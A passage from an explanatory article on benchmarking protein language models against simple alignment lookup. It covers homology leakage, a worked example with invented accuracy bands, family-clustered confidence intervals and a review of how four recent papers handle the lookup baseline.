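A useful summary of the fifth step is the share of catalytic mutants the model calls inactive minus the share of decoys it calls inactive. Lookup should score zero. In Mungall and Joachimiak's results, this difference is 95 percentage points for Fable 5.2 at high effort and 9 for Opus 4.6 at low effort.

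The last step can change how you read a whole table of scores. On ProteinArena, Claude Opus 4.6 found the full EC number for 9 of the 99 enzymes and the full CATH code for 17 of the 118 proteins. Its successor, Opus 4.7, found 25 and 58. The advantage on real sequences in the next-residue test (see "What pretraining has already shown the model") also grew between these two versions. More training on protein sequences could explain both increases, although Opus 4.7 may also reason better. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out earlier exposure for models of this kind.

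### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 test proteins, each with one question that a method gets right or wrong. The invented numbers below compare lookup with two models, A and B.

| Identity to closest training protein | Proteins | Lookup correct | A correct | B correct | Gain of A, in points | Gain of B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 600 | 540 | 510 | 564 | −5 | +4 |
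| 30–60% | 250 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 30% | 150 | 30 | 60 | 6 | +20 | −16 |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 720 | 720 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods score 72.0% overall, but A is slightly worse than lookup on familiar proteins and right twice as often on distant ones. Readers would miss this difference if a paper reported only the overall score. A laboratory could get 750 answers right by using lookup where a close relative exists and A where none does.

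B, by contrast, beats lookup on familiar proteins, perhaps because it combines several relatives instead of copying one, but it gets almost nothing right below 30%. It may default to common answers for unfamiliar proteins. B would be a poor choice for a newly sequenced organism with few known relatives, despite its lead in the largest band.

The overall tie also depends on the mix of proteins. If the three bands had 200, 300 and 500 proteins and the accuracies stayed the same, A would beat lookup by 9 points and B would trail it by 7.2 points. Random splits tend to put many proteins in the top band, which hides the strengths of a model like A and the weaknesses of one like B.

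Even when the gain is zero, A and lookup may get different proteins right. In the middle band, each gets 150 of the 250 right. These could be the same 150, or A could be right about 60 that lookup misses and wrong about 60 that lookup gets. In the second case, A clearly isn't reproducing lookup's answers, and combining the two methods might help. An audit should therefore report how many proteins only the model got right and how many only lookup got right, as well as the difference.

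How certain is A's 20-point gain below 30%? Suppose that only A is right on 40 of the 150 proteins and only lookup on 10. If the proteins were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 11 to 29 points. But members of a family tend to succeed or fail together. With m proteins per family and a correlation of ρ between the gains of two members, the interval widens by a factor of about

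√(1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

For 15 families of ten proteins and a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens by a factor of 2.3 and runs from about zero to 40 points. The seemingly clear advantage could be due to luck with a few families.

Family sizes vary in real data, so it is easier to estimate the interval by resampling. Each resample contains as many families as the original band, drawn at random with replacement, and includes every member of each family drawn. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains calculated from a few thousand resamples.

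*Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* also examines the docking dataset BM5, an extreme case of a misleading item count. Its nearly six million structures are computed arrangements of only 232 protein complexes, so an error bar that treated the structures as independent would be meaninglessly small.

### What four recent papers report

Wu and colleagues posted the first version of their lookup comparison in May 2025. Four later papers, the most recent being *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), give some idea of whether others have adopted the baseline, but they are too few to represent the field.

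| Paper | Test data | Rule on similar proteins | Alignment lookup reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProtTeX-CC* | 5% of its own dataset, and 2,500 outside proteins | None stated for the first, under 30% average similarity for the second | No, only retrieval with the model's own vectors |
| *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* | Three existing benchmarks | None stated between the example collection and the test proteins | No |
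| Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko | 1,444 Swiss-Prot proteins from a random split | None | No |
| *Trion-1* | 481 ProteinArena questions | Date and 30% cutoffs in the benchmark, none stated for the model's question-answering data | No |

*ProtTeX-CC* comes closest to reporting a lookup baseline. Its model receives solved examples from other proteins, and one table gives the score for copying the answer from the top example. Copying scores 29 to 35 on ROUGE-L, compared with 41 for the model without examples and up to 48 with them. But the search for examples uses vectors that mix the question with the protein, and in the model's last layer only about 6% of the attention goes to the protein. The search may therefore match questions better than it matches proteins, which would make it a weak substitute for MMseqs2.

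The examples improved the model's keyword score on the outside proteins from 19.6 to 22.0. Randomly chosen examples raised it to 21.4, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on finding a relevant protein. The model scored 72.9 on its own dataset. The gap could arise because the outside proteins are further from the training data, or because their annotations come from the unreviewed part of UniProt. Running lookup on both sets would help separate these explanations.

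*Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* cites Wu and colleagues but omits their baseline. Its system uses MMseqs2 and text similarity to choose examples from a collection of 79,926 questions and answers based on Swiss-Prot. The researchers removed near-duplicates within the collection but do not describe removing the test proteins from it. One of their benchmarks covers nearly all of Swiss-Prot, so up to about one in seven of its proteins could be in the collection.

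With these examples, GPT-4o averaged 19.9 on ROUGE-L across the four Mol-Instructions tasks, while lookup averaged 66.7 on the same tasks in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable because lookup could copy the benchmark's own stock phrases and GPT-4o's examples were worded differently. The paper also concludes that general-purpose models can outperform specialised ones, but its score for BioT5+ is 3.6, while Wu and colleagues report 62.4 after fine-tuning. A lookup row using the same example collection would have been a much better reference point.

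Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko are the most open about the problem. They fine-tuned Ministral 3, a small general-purpose model, to write a protein's function and source organism from its sequence. Their grader gave 42.6% of the function descriptions zero out of ten and 12.7% full marks. They call this pattern "retrieval-like behaviour" and acknowledge that their random split doesn't control for homology. Even when its description got full marks, the model named the right organism only half the time. For example, it described a pig protein perfectly but attributed it to humans.

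The model also learned to cite papers, because the training answers ended with PubMed numbers. About 31% of its answers include at least one PubMed number, but only 3.5% of those share a number with the reference. Like UniProt accessions, these numbers are arbitrary, so the mismatch is evidence that the model is not recalling the protein's own record. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko treat the wrong numbers as fabricated. Researchers could easily check whether these numbers appear in the records of the closest training proteins, and frequent matches would be strong evidence of homology transfer.

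*Trion-1* uses the strictest test set of the four. Its better version answered 62.16% correctly, against 62.37% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of one question out of 481. The paper claims strict homology control for structure prediction but doesn't describe any for its question-answering data, which come from Swiss-Prot. Some of its contributors also worked on *AMix-2*, so they may have reused that model's filtered data.

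Neither paper runs lookup on these questions. Qiu and colleagues explain that alignment tools aren't designed to write free-form answers, but lookup can copy the answer to the same type of question from the closest training protein. The benchmark has only 16 question types, many with a short list of possible answers, so always giving the most common answer might score well on some of them. For "What targeting signals are present in this protein?", that answer could be "none".

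The 2D-ProteinRAG paper, *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering*, includes a BLAST baseline, but a language model writes the answers. Plain lookup would take even less compute. Comparing 481 test proteins with all of Swiss-Prot requires about 276 million comparisons, which would take less than three minutes on one CPU at the speed Wu and colleagues report for MMseqs2.
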